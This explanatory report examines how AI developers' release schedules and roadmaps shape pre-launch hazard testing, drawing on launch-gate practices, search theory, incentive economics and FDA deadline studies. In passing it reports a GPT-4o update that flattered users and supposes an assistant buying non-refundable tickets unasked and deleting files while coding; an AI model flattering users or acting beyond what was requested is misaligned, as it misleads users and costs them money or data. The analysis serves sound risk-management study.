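# How release schedules and product roadmaps shape which risks AI developers notice

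## How an AI model gets from plan to launch, and who looks for hazards on the way

AI developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sell access to models. These are programs, trained on large amounts of text and other data, that answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Each company releases new models or updates many times a year, at a rate called its *release cadence*. Before a launch, staff and sometimes outside testers look for hazards, which are ways the model could cause harm, such as helping someone break into a computer network or encouraging a distressed user's delusion. They don't have time to look for every hazard. How much the release schedule and product plan determine which ones they look for is an open question and is hard to study.

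### From the roadmap to a candidate

A model usually starts as an entry on a *roadmap*, the plan for what the company will build and ship, in what order and by when. Product and research leaders draw it up, and companies rarely publish it. The roadmap affects safety long before anyone tests the model, because it defines what the product is for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. According to the paper, planning comes first and "determines what kinds of impacts are emphasised", as well as whom the company consults and how much risk it will accept. Planning should cover unintended uses and foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use, but the paper reports that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. If the plan is for a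 coding assistant, the tests will tend to focus on code, and someone has to make a separate effort to ask what happens when a lonely teenager treats the assistant as a friend.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stages in unusual detail. OpenAI published it in May, after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users. The company says its staff first fine-tune a base model on ideal answers written by people or other models. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The researchers who set the weights of those signals therefore have a strong influence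 on the model's behaviour, before any launch reviewer has seen it.

Engineers test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one candidate for launch, so a side effect that only the combination produces cannot show up until late. The *test window* is the time between a near-final model and its planned launch. If training overruns and the launch date does not move, the test window shrinks.

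Companies seldom say how long the testing window was. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) mentions "multiple weeks" of finding weaknesses and hardening the system. For GPT-6 Astra, the only source is an outside estimate. *GPT 6* puts the end of pre-training (the long first phase of training) around July 2026, a pause in reinforcement learning on 14 August, a restart on 28 August and the release on 3 September. If the restarted training went into the released model, the final version was less than a week old at launch. If that training was for a successor, testers may have had nearly three weeks.

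A model can also change while people are testing it. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that early testers of GPT-6.2 complained of unproductive loops and of tasks the model ended too soon. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. Unless someone reruns the safety tests after a late change, the results describe a slightly different model from the one on sale.

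### Four checks, and which of them could stop a launch

OpenAI listed four kinds of check on a candidate.

- Offline evaluations run the model through fixed sets of problems in mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The company treats the scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be.
- In spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks", experienced model designers spend a good deal of time talking with the model and judge how it comes across.
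- Safety evaluations ask whether the model meets the company's safety bar.
- A small *A/B test* comes last: some users get the new version, and the company compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of everyone else.

A *launch gate* is a check that a model must pass before launch. A *blocking evaluation* is a test whose bad result can stop the launch, while the result of a *tracking evaluation* is recorded but cannot stop the launch by itself. According to OpenAI, only its safety evaluations included blocking tests, and those were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". Results from the other three checks informed the decision to launch but did not settle it. The company also tested answers to questions about suicide and health, but did not say whether a bad result would delay a launch. Its tests for deception and hallucination (confidently stating made-up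 information) served mostly to track progress.

This arrangement reflects a view of danger in which a bad person asks for something harmful and the model complies. A model that misleads a well-meaning user did not fit that view, so any test for it had less influence over the launch.

The safety evaluations also included two more intensive checks that applied only to certain launches. Staff tested models that might be at the frontier of capability for the ability to cause severe harm, such as through cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also carried out *red teaming*, deliberate attempts to make the model behave badly, for frontier models and for launches with "risky new product surfaces". Someone therefore has to classify a launch before testing starts, mostly using facts from the roadmap about whether it is a flagship or a minor change and whether the product does anything new. This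 seems to me the most direct link between product plans and safety testing that any company has publicly described.

In the same document, OpenAI promised to start treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. The division above therefore describes spring 2025, and OpenAI may work differently now.

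### The decision and its paper trail

OpenAI does not name the person or committee that makes the final decision to launch a model. Its only statement about who approved the GPT-4o update is that "we decided to launch the model", so outsiders cannot tell which test results reached the people who decided, or in what form.

The people who decide whether to launch a model can also respond to a worrying test result by changing who gets the model or what safeguards it has, without changing the launch date. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a limited preview on 26 June 2026 and began the ChatGPT rollout 13 days later. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company sells one underlying model as two products: Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, and Mythos, which organisations must apply for.

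System cards and release notes publicly record parts of this process. A *system card* reports a model's tests and known risks. OpenAI publishes system cards for major launches, usually too late for outsiders to influence the decision to launch. For example, it dated the GPT-5.5 card 23 April 2026, the day of the release. Smaller launches may not get a card. For o3-pro, a version of the o3 model that thinks for longer, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* refer readers to the o3 card.

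A *safety framework* is a developer's written policy on which severe risks it tests for and how it acts on the results. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) also published a companion document to meet Californian and European rules, which covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

### How fast the launches come

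The table lists OpenAI's and Anthropic's main models from August 2025 to November 2026. It leaves out OpenAI's small updates and cheaper variants, and Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet and small Haiku lines.

| OpenAI | Date | Days since last | Anthropic | Date | Days since last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | – | Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 Nov 2025 | 97 | Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 111 |
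| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 29 | Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 73 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 56 | Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 28 | Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 49 | Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 | Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sept 2026 | 56 | Fable 5.1 | 1 Sept 2026 | 39 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 Nov 2026 | 75 | Opus 5.5 | 22 Sept 2026 | 21 |
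| | | | Fable 5.2 | 9 Nov 2026 | 48 |
| **Median gap** | | **56** | | | **45** |

The Anthropic dates come from the company's *Release notes* and its Fable 5.2 announcement. The dates for GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and the ChatGPT rollout of GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI's release notes. The remaining dates come from third parties: 9to5Mac for GPT-5; ScriptByAI for GPT-5.5; Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra; and Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026) for GPT-6.2. The exact days for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 come from *GPT-5.6 Release Preview* by a blogger, DrMBL, though 9to5Mac confirms the months.

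The medians depend on which models are counted. Without GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, OpenAI's rises to 75 days, and with Sonnet and Haiku included, Anthropic's falls to 24. This makes the medians a poor basis for ranking the two companies, but Anthropic did speed up. Each of its gaps up to April 2026 was at least 70 days, and none since has exceeded 48. OpenAI's main models show no such trend, but it releases many other models and updates in between. From 5 February to 18 March 2026, its release notes list six new models or model updates in ChatGPT and its coding tool.

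Developers also withdraw models quickly. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after its launch, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* show GPT-5.5 leaving in October, less than six months after its launch. If an outside researcher needs half a year to study a model, ChatGPT users may no longer be able to choose it by the time the study is finished.

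Companies develop several models at once, so the time between two releases doesn't show how long the later model was tested. GPT-5.2 came out 29 days after GPT-5.1, but Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told reporters that the work had gone on for many months, according to Parameter. The reason for a release date can also be hard to establish. 9to5Mac presents GPT-5.2 as a "code red" response to Google's Gemini. Simo said that the code red had brought more resources to ChatGPT but was not the specific reason for releasing the model that week. Simo had an obvious interest in saying this, but it may be true.

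### Looked for, seen, acted on

A hazard changes a launch only if someone looks for it, the people who decide on the launch learn of it, and they act on it. Suppose a company plans to launch a travel assistant in six weeks, and the assistant occasionally buys a non-refundable ticket when a user asks only for a price.

An assistant designed to find the best fare may launch with a fault that leads it to make purchases the user did not request. Perhaps no one counts these purchases, because the roadmap's goal is "find the best fare" and the tests measure only that. Or a tester notices two of them and enters them in a spreadsheet with three hundred other comments, but the head of product, who decides whether to launch, reads a one-page summary of average scores instead. Or the summary mentions the fault in its first line, but the head of product reckons that it is rare, launches on the planned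 day and schedules a fix for the following month.

The customers lose their money in all three versions, which are hard to tell apart from outside the company, but the remedies have little in common. A wider set of tests would help the company that never looked, but not the one whose head of product already knew. Time pressure could plausibly cause a failure at any of the steps, so evidence that a rushed product did harm does not by itself show that the rush kept anyone from noticing the hazard.

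### The missing comparison

The effect of a release schedule is hard to measure because companies launch each model only once. They can't compare what testers find when a model launches after two weeks of testing with what they find when the same model launches after ten. After an incident, there is usually no way to check the easy claim that more time would have caught the fault.

More testing time does not always make a fault more likely to be found. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, and that testers' conversations resemble those of users. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*. That is about 39 percent for 5,000 test conversations and 63 percent for 10,000, so a longer testing period helps. But if the fault arises only in a kind of conversation that no tester thinks to try, the chance is zero however many conversations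 they run. More time then helps only if testers use it to try other kinds of conversation. After launch, a million user conversations a day would produce about 100 cases of the fault daily. A problem that surfaces within days of launch is therefore weak evidence that the testing was rushed.

Comparing fast companies with slow ones does not solve this problem. A company that launches often may also have more money, more safety staff and more users to report faults. Its models may be more capable and so have hazards that a slower rival has not yet encountered. Its updates may be smaller, with less in each that can go wrong. It may publish more about its failures, which would make it look worse than a company that publishes less. Hazards can also affect the schedule. If testers find something serious and the company delays the launch to fix it, the table will show a long gap, which someone who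 knew only the dates might attribute to a relaxed schedule.

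## Theory: why a deadline would narrow the search for hazards

Without a direct comparison of short and long test windows, the evidence has to be judged against what theory predicts. Management scholars, economists and naval analysts have studied how people divide limited time among too many things worth examining, though their subjects were manufacturers, teachers and submarines rather than AI developers. Their work can explain how a deadline might narrow a search and which hazards would drop out first, but not how large the effect is at any particular company.

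### Attention inside a company

In 1947 the American social scientist Herbert Simon argued that people fall short of full rationality largely because they cannot attend to everything. They overlook some of their options and some of the consequences. Scholars call this *bounded rationality*. Organisations cope by giving each member a limited job, which directs but also confines that person's attention. Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and organizations*, cite a 1958 study in which Dearborn and Simon found that industrial executives saw the aspects of a situation that related to their own department's goals.

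*Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (Ocasio, 1997) builds a general theory of companies on this idea. In this theory, attention means noticing and interpreting things and putting time and effort into them. People in a company attend to *issues*, which are the problems, opportunities and threats they have categories for, and to *answers*, which are the actions they know how to take. At an AI developer, the risk that the model might help a hacker is an issue, while hacking tests and a filter that blocks hacking requests are answers.

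The theory has three principles:

- *Focus of attention*: decision-makers can attend to only a few issues and answers at a time, and what they do depends on which ones.
- *Situated attention*: what they attend to depends on the situation they are in, more than on what sort of people they are.
- *Structural distribution of attention*: the company's rules, resources and relationships determine who ends up in which situation, and with which issues in front of them.

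Ocasio's case for situated attention relies on field experiments on littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues. People littered less in a clean place than in a dirty one, and even less after seeing someone else litter in a clean place, apparently because it reminded them of the rule. This is good evidence that small cues shift attention, although a car park is a very different setting from a launch meeting.

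The situations that affect what people notice in a company are mostly meetings, reports and procedures. Ocasio lists their relevant features, including a meeting's agenda, its length and the deadline for a response. People also rank issues according to their incentives, and they tend to prefer answers the company already has the resources to carry out.

Suppose a launch review meets for an hour, five days before the planned date. The agenda covers the hazards the company has tests for, because those have scores to discuss. One researcher worries that some users will come to depend on the model emotionally. The worry has no score, nobody is responsible for it, and nobody knows a fix that would take less than five days. On Ocasio's account, it will get little attention, even if everyone in the room would call it serious when asked. The hazard could be missed at either of two steps. Perhaps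 nobody looked for it because no test existed, or perhaps the researcher saw it but had no way to raise it with the people deciding.

A deadline that narrows the search could still improve a team's work on the hazards already on its list because, as Ocasio stresses, people are faster and more accurate when they concentrate on a few issues. The theory is also hard to refute, since someone could attribute the outcome of any launch, good or bad, to some earlier meeting. Ocasio uses it to explain both companies that adapt well and companies that do not, and concedes that its mechanisms are very general.

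Later work treats attention as more than a fixed amount to share out. In *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm*, Joseph, Laureiro-Martinez and colleagues, including Ocasio (2024), argue that its quality also matters, which depends on whether people sustain it, understand the issue in detail and agree on what to watch. They also note that the 1997 version of the theory did not consider how a company's meetings and reporting lines change. At the telecoms company Ericsson, for instance, staff revived or reinvented channels that a top-down restructuring had disrupted. An AI developer on a short release cycle might keep steady attention on a slow hazard by assigning it to a team whose work runs across launches.

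There is little direct evidence about meetings such as launch reviews. *The attention-based view* (Brielmaier and Friesl, 2022) reviews 173 articles that used the theory and finds that researchers had mostly studied the attention of whole organisations and largely overlooked particular settings such as board meetings. Studies of those settings would be the most useful for understanding launch reviews.

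### Dividing a short test window

Unlike Ocasio's theory, the mathematics of search provides a way to work out which hazards a team should drop when time runs short, at least for an idealised team. The mathematician Bernard Koopman developed it for the US Navy and wrote up the results in a 1946 report, *Search and Screening*. Koopman (1957) later covered much of the same material in a public journal.

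In *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, Engler (1970) describes a search for a submarine or a downed pilot in one of several regions of sea. The searcher knows the probability that the target is in each region and must decide how to divide a fixed travel distance among them. Even a methodical searcher makes navigational errors and crosses some water twice, so each extra mile covers less new water than the last. If the searcher travels a distance *L* in a region of area *A*, and can see across a strip of width *W*, the chance of finding the target, if it is there, is 1 − exp(−*WL*/*A*). As *L* increases, this chance rises quickly at first, then slowly, and never reaches 1.

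Testers looking for faults in a model also repeat themselves, so the same formula is a reasonable first guess for them, with hazards in place of regions and days in place of miles. Each hazard has a weight *w* for how much it matters to find it, based on how bad it would be and how likely the model is to have it. If the model has the hazard, testers who spend *t* days looking for it will find it with probability 1 − exp(−*rt*). The rate *r* is higher for hazards that take less time to find. The team has *T* days in total and wants to find as much weight as it can.

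After *t* days on a hazard, further testing adds to the expected weight found at a rate of *w r* exp(−*rt*) per day. This rate falls as *t* grows, because the team has probably found the hazard already if it is there. If the rate is 2 units per day for one hazard and 1 for another, the team gains by moving time from the second to the first until the rates are equal. In the best plan, therefore, every hazard that gets any time ends at the same rate, usually written λ.

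For an untested hazard, the value of an hour of testing starts at *w r*. If that is below λ, the value of another hour spent on something else, the best plan leaves the hazard out. Each remaining hazard gets time *t* = ln(*w r*/λ)/*r*, with λ set so that the times add up to *T*. A shorter window raises λ, so the best plan leaves out more hazards.

An example with invented numbers shows how severe this can be. Say A is a trick that gets the model to give hacking advice, B is a tendency to delete files while coding, and C is emotional dependence that builds over weeks of use.

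| Hazard | Weight *w* | Rate *r* per day | Starting value *w r* | With 30 days | With 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 6.6 days, 96% chance | 3.9 days, 86% chance |
| B | 6 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 7.6 days, 90% chance | 3.1 days, 61% chance |
| C | 8 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 15.7 days, 54% chance | no time, no chance |

C gets more than half of a 30-day window but none of a seven-day one, although the team considers it more important than B. This is because a day spent on C has only about a 5 percent chance of finding it. Moving one day from B to C in the seven-day plan would gain about 0.4 units of expected weight and lose about 0.8.

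C gets time only when the window exceeds about 10 days. At that point A and B have about five days each, and λ has fallen to 0.4, low enough for C to be included. C then gets almost four-fifths of each extra day. A manager who cuts the window from 30 days to seven takes nearly 16 of the 23 lost days from C, perhaps without ever discussing it.

This is a stronger result than "less time means less testing". A conscientious team with no bias towards the launch and perfect knowledge of its odds would still drop the slow hazard. Someone who later saw that the company had spent no time on C might wrongly infer that nobody there cared about it.

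### How far the result depends on the numbers

*Search and Screening* took the probabilities as known, but *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans* (2022) points out that a target's assumed distribution is always subjective and that no true one exists. The weights *w* are likewise the planners' opinion. In the seven-day window, C would need a weight above 14 to get any time. If the planners gave it 80, because they thought the harm ten times as bad, it would take six of the seven days and B would get none. A short window forces the planners to leave something out, but their judgement of severity still affects what they leave out. A company could therefore protect the search time for a slow hazard by writing down in advance that the hazard is severe, and a safety framework can do this.

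The example also assumes that the team cannot make up for a short window by hiring. If the company could instead give each hazard its own team for the whole window, the chances of finding them in seven days would be 97 percent for A, 88 percent for B and 30 percent for C, up from zero. Extending the window to 30 days would raise C's chance to 78 percent and A's to nearly 100. Unlimited staff would therefore end the complete neglect of the slow hazard, but a short deadline would still lower its chance the most, because no team can observe a month of use in a week.

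If automated testing made A and B ten times faster to find and did nothing for C, the team could spend 4.6 of its seven days on C and would have a 21 percent chance of finding it. Better tools for hazards that are quick to find can therefore help with the slow ones, provided the company does not respond by giving the team less time.

The exponential formula may also be wrong for some hazards. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) considered the curve fairly realistic for many military searches but saw "definite drawbacks" elsewhere. One drawback for hazard testing is that the curve gives even a slow hazard some chance of appearing on the first day. If emotional dependence never shows before the third week, a seven-day test has no chance of finding it, however many testers take part.

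The most important assumption is that the team has listed its hazards in advance. A hazard that is not on the list, like a conversation that no tester thinks to try, goes untested however much time the team has before release.

### When the date is what people are judged on

Everyone in the worked example wants to find hazards. Real staff also want raises, promotions and their managers' approval, and a manager can see a missed launch date much more easily than a hazard that nobody looked for.

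Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analysed jobs in which the employer can measure some tasks but not others. Their opening example is a teacher paid according to pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes expected teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression. Holmstrom and Milgrom argued more generally that when a job has several parts, incentive pay both makes people work harder and directs their attention towards the part that earns the reward.

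Their model of a home-repair contractor is closer to a product launch. The contractor can put effort into finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, or into care and helpful advice, which the homeowner cannot. A job done without care is worth nothing. Up to a point, the contractor does not mind working, so with a fixed wage the homeowner can ask for a sensible mix and get it. If the homeowner adds a bonus for punctuality, every hour of care costs the contractor part of the bonus, so all the effort moves to finishing on time and the job becomes worthless. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the contractor does not mind financial risk.

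Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why contracts for remodelling a home seldom reward punctuality, although delays are common and disruptive, while commercial building contracts often do. They suggest this is because commercial buyers can set quality standards and check them. Applied to AI, this implies that pressure to meet a date least weakens the search for hazards a company already tests for well, and most weakens the search for hazards such as C in the example, which are slow to show and hard to score.

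The result is extreme because the contractor in the model can move any hour from one task to the other and has no preference between them. Many safety researchers care a good deal about the hazards they study and would keep looking for them without a reward. The two kinds of work can also support each other, as when an engineer fixing crashes before a launch comes across a dangerous behaviour. In the economists' equations, rewarding the measured task becomes more attractive when one task makes another easier.

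Some evidence suggests that workers respond as the theory predicts. Jonaityte and Warglien report that studies have found that workers on piece rates are less likely to help their colleagues, and that people often concentrate their effort before an evaluation and slacken afterwards. They think rational calculation and limited attention could explain the second pattern equally well. Under either explanation, a launch schedule would have similar practical effects.

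Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to give one person the tasks that are easy to measure and another the tasks that are hard to measure, and to attach strong rewards only to the first job. For an AI developer, this would mean a safety team whose pay and standing do not depend on the launch date. But Ocasio's theory suggests that a team separate from the launch may have no place in the meeting where the launch is decided. The team would then be better at looking for hazards but would have more trouble getting anyone else to notice them.

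### Late fixes and early checks

Deadlines can also do damage that appears only in the next product. Repenning (2001), in *Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development*, modelled a manufacturer that launches one product a year and takes two years to develop each, so its engineers always have one product in early planning and another in final design and testing. Early work, such as finding out what customers need, does not help the product about to launch, but it prevents errors in the next one. If engineers complete a fraction *f* of the early work, the chance of an error in each design task the following year is *a* + *b*(1 − *f*), where *a* is the part that early work cannot prevent and *b* is the part that it can.

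The launch date in the model is fixed, and when time is short, engineers work first on the product closest to launch. Repenning had heard managers describe such a rule, including a project manager at one company who said that "the only thing they shoot you for is missing product launch". Under this rule, engineers leave the early work on the next product to repair a troubled one. The next product then has more errors, and fixing them takes engineers away from the product after it. Repenning calls this unplanned late repair *fire fighting*.

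Whether the company recovers depends on how far it falls behind. In two simulations, the workload rose for one year. The company eventually returned to normal after a 20 percent rise, but never recovered from a 25 percent rise and ended up doing hardly any early work and making worse products. The tipping point lies between the two. For one set of numbers, Repenning shows that a company that completes 60 percent of its early work will complete about 70 percent the next year and nearly 95 percent the year after, while one that completes only 40 percent will complete about 25 percent the next year and less after that.

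These thresholds depend on chosen parameters, so they give no reason to expect a 25 percent rule at an AI company. The conditions for a trap are more useful. A company always recovers if it has enough engineers to cope even after skipping all its early work, and it always declines if it has too few to do the work properly even in a good year. Between those extremes it can recover or decline, and the busier its staff, the smaller the shock needed to push it into decline.

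In AI development, the early work in Repenning's model would include asking how a planned feature could hurt people and building tests for it before the model is ready. The fires would be faults that testers find in the last week before release. If the same people handle both, each urgent repair delays the construction of tests for the next model, so the company can check for fewer hazards when it launches that one. The comparison is loose, since the early work in Repenning's model prevents errors, whereas a new test only detects them. Still, it suggests that researchers would miss the effect if they compared each model's test window only with that model's own faults, because a company might rush one model without visible harm and see the consequences in the next.

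### The case for launching often

OpenAI does not share the assumption made so far in this section that the search for hazards ends on launch day. Its *How we think about safety and alignment*, published by early March 2025, describes how the company changed its mind about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people can. The company used to expect AGI to arrive as a sudden jump, which developers could prepare for only by treating weak models with far more caution than they seemed to need. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It calls this *iterative deployment*, and holds that in such a world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

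This argument has a lot of merit, partly because a test window of any length may miss hazards that are not on anyone's list. Millions of users will try things that no tester thought of, and even the one-in-10,000 fault described earlier would turn up every day. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the newest version of the argument. Since no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, the company wants to combine tests before launch with limited, closely monitored use and the ability to pause or roll back.

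Waiting longer also brings diminishing returns. In the worked example, testing A at the start adds expected weight at a rate of 5 units a day, but by the end of the thirtieth day the rate from testing has fallen to about 0.18. A developer could fairly argue that the team would learn less from day 31 in the laboratory than from a day of careful use by a few thousand people.

Small releases have other advantages. If a company changes one thing and users report a new fault, its engineers know where to look, and they can restore the previous version without losing much. If it saves up 20 changes for a single launch, they may have to test the changes in many combinations. Missing a date also matters less when the next one is two weeks away, so the company has less reason to release a feature before it is ready. This would weaken both mechanisms that Repenning and the two economists describe. Researchers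 have tried to measure the net effect in software projects that moved to rapid releases.

Search theory also supports the argument, provided the model changes substantially between searches. Engler describes a property that Koopman noticed. If a first search fails, the target stays put and the searcher gets more time, the best plan for the extra time brings the totals to exactly what they would have been in one long search. A team that had four separate seven-day windows with the same model, and kept its notes, could therefore treat them as 28 days. C would get about 14 of those days and a 51 percent chance of discovery. But if each window brings a substantially new model, so that the old results no longer count, the team starts again each time and C gets nothing in any of the four.

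The argument for frequent releases depends heavily on how much changes between them. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) reports that Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them, but doubted that OpenAI's systems would always differ so little. OpenAI partly agrees, since its own document describes lessons from earlier models as useful but "not definitive" for future systems.

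"Iterative" can also describe two different practices. A company can release many models to everyone in quick succession, or it can release one model to a widening circle of people and stop at each stage to look at the results. OpenAI's 2026 statement is closer to the second. Miles Brundage, who was at the company in 2019 and later led its policy research, says that year's release of GPT-2 was too. He wrote on X that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He disputes the company's current account, which attributes its caution over GPT-2 to the old belief in a sudden jump. Releasing in stages takes time, so a tight deadline can cut it short, just as it cuts testing short.

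### Harm that feedback reaches too late

Learning from use works when a company notices harm soon and can undo it. The number of people a fault affects is roughly the number of cases per day multiplied by the days the company takes to notice and reverse it. At 100 cases a day, a fault that takes three days to notice and one day to reverse affects about 400 people. If the company takes six months to notice, the fault affects about 18,000.

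Slow harm does not meet the first condition. Suppose that emotional dependence takes six months of use to become visible. At the recent pace of releases, a loyal user would have talked to three or four different models by then. Even with excellent records, the company would struggle to tell which model was responsible, and it might already have retired that model. A short test window drops this kind of hazard, hazard C, first, and frequent releases are also poor at revealing it, so they do not make up for the short testing.

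Some harm stays hidden because the people affected have no reason or no means to report it. A criminal who gets useful help from a model will not complain. A user who gets a confident but false answer may never find out. People may also like the behaviour that harms them, as some did with the flattering GPT-4o update, and their feedback then misleads the company.

Other harm is easy to see but permanent. A company can restore an earlier model, but it cannot recover a deleted archive, recall stolen data or bring back someone who has died. It also cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone may have a copy. OpenAI allows for such cases and says that it might test models whose risks would be unacceptable, even considering their benefits, in controlled settings or limit them to trusted users. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute,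 a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that gradual rollouts could still expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers had fully mitigated them.

Brundage's main objection concerned the burden of proof. He saw in OpenAI's account of GPT-2 an attitude that people who raise concerns are alarmists who need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", and that otherwise the company should "just keep shipping". Whether or not that is a fair reading of OpenAI, such a rule would make slow or hidden hazards much harder to act on. Testers can often produce strong evidence of a quick, visible fault within a week, but they will usually have little evidence of a slow or hidden one before the launch, and the company may have little more by the time the next model is ready.

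## Deadlines and safety in drug approval, software and spaceflight

A few older fields have better evidence of how deadlines affect safety than AI does, because AI companies cannot compare rushed and unrushed launches of the same model. A drug regulator decides hundreds of similar applications against a known deadline, and doctors report harm from the approved drugs for years afterwards. Mozilla logged its tests of the Firefox browser before and after it moved from roughly yearly releases to one every six weeks. Spaceflight has too few accidents for statistics, but the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 recorded in detail how managers and engineers treated a hazard while trying to keep to a schedule.

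### Drugs approved just before a deadline

For two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing a new drug, and critics complained that it was too slow. A 1992 law let the agency collect fees from drug companies and, in return, set target times for reviews. The target was six months for priority drugs, which improve significantly on existing drugs or treat conditions that have no satisfactory therapy. For standard drugs it was 12 months, cut to 10 after 1997. The FDA had to finish nine in ten reviews on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars for staff. Once a review missed its date, it could no longer count towards the target, so reviewers had much less reason to hurry.

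*Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the two months before their FDA review deadline with drugs approved at other times. The drugs approved just before the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of a later black-box warning, the most serious warning on a US drug label. (The odds are the number of drugs with the problem divided by the number without it.) The estimates were very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8 for withdrawals. FDA officials disputed the result in the journal that published the paper.

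Carpenter returned to the question with new colleagues and a longer run of data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012). They first checked whether the deadlines changed the timing of decisions, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. Before the law, approvals in the sixth month had been unusually rare. For standard drugs, approvals bunched in the twelfth month while the target was 12 months, and in the tenth once the target was 10. This pattern is hard to explain by anything except the deadlines.

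The safety analysis covered 337 drugs submitted from 1993 onwards. The statistical model adjusted for the disease, the year, the drug's priority status, how many drugs already treated the same condition and how many drugs the manufacturer had previously brought to market. Approval in the last two months before the review deadline was still associated with 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Safety alerts were also more common, but discontinuations of particular doses or forms of a drug were not significantly more common.

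In its own count, the FDA found new boxed warnings for 19 of 226 drugs approved away from the deadline, or 8.4 percent. If that is the normal rate, the first of these ratios, 3.27, implies that about 23 percent of deadline approvals would get such a warning.

FDA staff did not accept the new results either. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli said the data set contained clear errors and the analysis left out obvious confounding variables. After they corrected both, the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant. All three also co-wrote *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, which Schick, Miller and colleagues published in 2017. This larger team, which included the head of the agency's drug surveillance office, examined 219 drugs submitted from late 1997 and launched before the end of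 2009, and found no link between the timing of approval and later boxed warnings or withdrawals. Priority drugs were 3.51 times as likely to get a later boxed warning, but according to Mezher (2017) in *FDA Officials*, the officials pointed out that doctors accept more risk in drugs for serious conditions.

The FDA has an interest in this conclusion, and a null result from a small sample does not show there is no effect. Only 11 of the 219 drugs were withdrawn. Suppose that 80 of the 219 were deadline approvals and that these included 7 of the 11 withdrawals. The odds ratio would be 3.2, but it would fall to 1.5 if a recheck of the records moved two of the seven to the other group. Whether the effect looks large or negligible can therefore depend on a few disputed approval dates.

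The comparison would have problems even with cleaner data. Drugs approved "at other times" include easy cases that reviewers finished early and difficult ones that they sent back to the manufacturer and approved much later, with more information. Either kind might be safer than drugs approved at a deadline, even if nobody rushed. There is strong evidence that deadlines influenced the FDA's decisions, but only weak evidence that they made approved drugs several times more dangerous. A smaller effect remains quite plausible.

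### Approvals before the holidays

No law requires drug regulators to finish their reviews by Christmas. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, looked for clusters of approvals around such dates in data going back to 1980, covering 3,312 US drug applications and 4,871 approvals in Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15 percent of approvals in the United States and 21 percent elsewhere, compared with a little over 8 percent if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States but not in other countries, and before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the West.

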